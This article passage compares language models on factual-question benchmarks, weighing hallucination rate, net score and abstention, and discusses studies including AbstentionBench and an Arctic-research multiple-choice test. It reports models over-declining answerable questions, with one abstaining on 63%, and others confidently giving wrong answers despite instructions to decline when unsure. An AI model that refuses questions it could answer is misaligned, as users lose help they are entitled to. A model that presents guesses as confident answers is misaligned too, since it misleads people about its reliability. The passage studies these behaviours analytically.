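Claude answered about 9 more questions correctly than Gemini and about 17 more incorrectly. It would score higher than Gemini only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. Someone who checks every answer may prefer Claude, but Gemini is safer for someone who can't.

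### Why the rankings disagree

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the November leaderboard, at 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46 on that measure. By the same calculation as for Carbon, it gave at most about 48 right answers per 100 questions. Carbon made a few more errors but gave at least ten more right answers.

The two measures differed even more for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model came first on both net score and accuracy but 15th on hallucination rate.

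One reason is that the denominator of the hallucination rate shrinks as a model learns more. If Claude Fable 5.1 learned the answers to the 10 questions per 100 that it declined or got only partly right, it would give 78 right answers and the same 22 wrong ones. Its net score would rise from 46 to 56, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% to 100%.

A model that knows little can have a low hallucination rate. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, so more than half of its definite answers were wrong. About a quarter of Claude Fable 5.1's definite answers were wrong, although its hallucination rate was much higher.

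The net score also has a weakness, because a model can earn 0 by declining every question. Jackson and colleagues noted in November 2025 that a score of 0 would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested, the best of which scored 4.8. On the same version of the test, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 33 in April 2026, and Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 44 by September. The 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it.

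Much of this rise reflects greater knowledge. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at 57% and a net score of 20, which implies a hallucination rate of 86%. In November 2026, the most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, with a hallucination rate of 69%. On all three dates, the most accurate models gave wrong answers to most of the questions they didn't answer correctly, even though they were instructed to decline if unsure.

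Newer versions don't always decline more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5. The newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

### The cost of declining too much

The models in AbstentionBench rarely declined answerable questions. On most question sets, nearly all their abstentions were appropriate, though the judge's access to the labels may have improved this result too.

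Methods that make models more cautious can change how reliably they decline. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared their reward, which trains a model to stop early, with a probe that stops the reasoning when a question looks unanswerable. On one Qwen3 model, the probe led to 33.3% of the answerable questions being declined, compared with 18.4% for the reward. The model trained with the reward was also slightly better at declining the unanswerable questions.

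Some commercial models decline even more often. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings from Arctic research. Each question had one right answer, three wrong ones, and an option to abstain. In a second version, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one, so abstaining was the only correct choice.

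The table shows six of the models. The numbers of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Declined | Declined, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52 | 48 | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58 | 42 | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 38 | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 19 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
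| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 21 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34 | 3 | 63.0% | 74.1% |

When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT Astra gave about 23 fewer right answers per 100 questions than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, but also about 39 fewer wrong ones. Even random guessing on the questions Astra declined would have added about 16 right answers, along with 47 wrong ones. Whether Astra declined too often depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, Astra scores 31 and Sol about 15. With no penalty, Sol leads by about 23 points.

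Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right option is available. This is too strict, because a model that doesn't know an obscure finding has good reason to decline. But declining often doesn't prove good judgement. Claude Sonnet 5 declined more questions than Claude Fable 5.1, gave fewer right answers and made about as many errors.

Removing the right option made the eight models decline only 5 percentage points more often on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Claude had chosen the right option on about 45 of every 100 questions, but it declined only about 11 more when that option was removed. If its other responses stayed the same, it switched to a wrong option on roughly three-quarters of the questions it had got right. Many of those right answers may have come from picking the most plausible option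 rather than from knowing the finding.

The wording of the choices may explain part of this result. The extra option was "I abstain from answering" rather than "None of these", so models could not directly indicate that all the other choices were wrong. Wilcox and colleagues also used language models to write and check the questions, without review by Arctic scientists, so some options marked wrong may be defensible.
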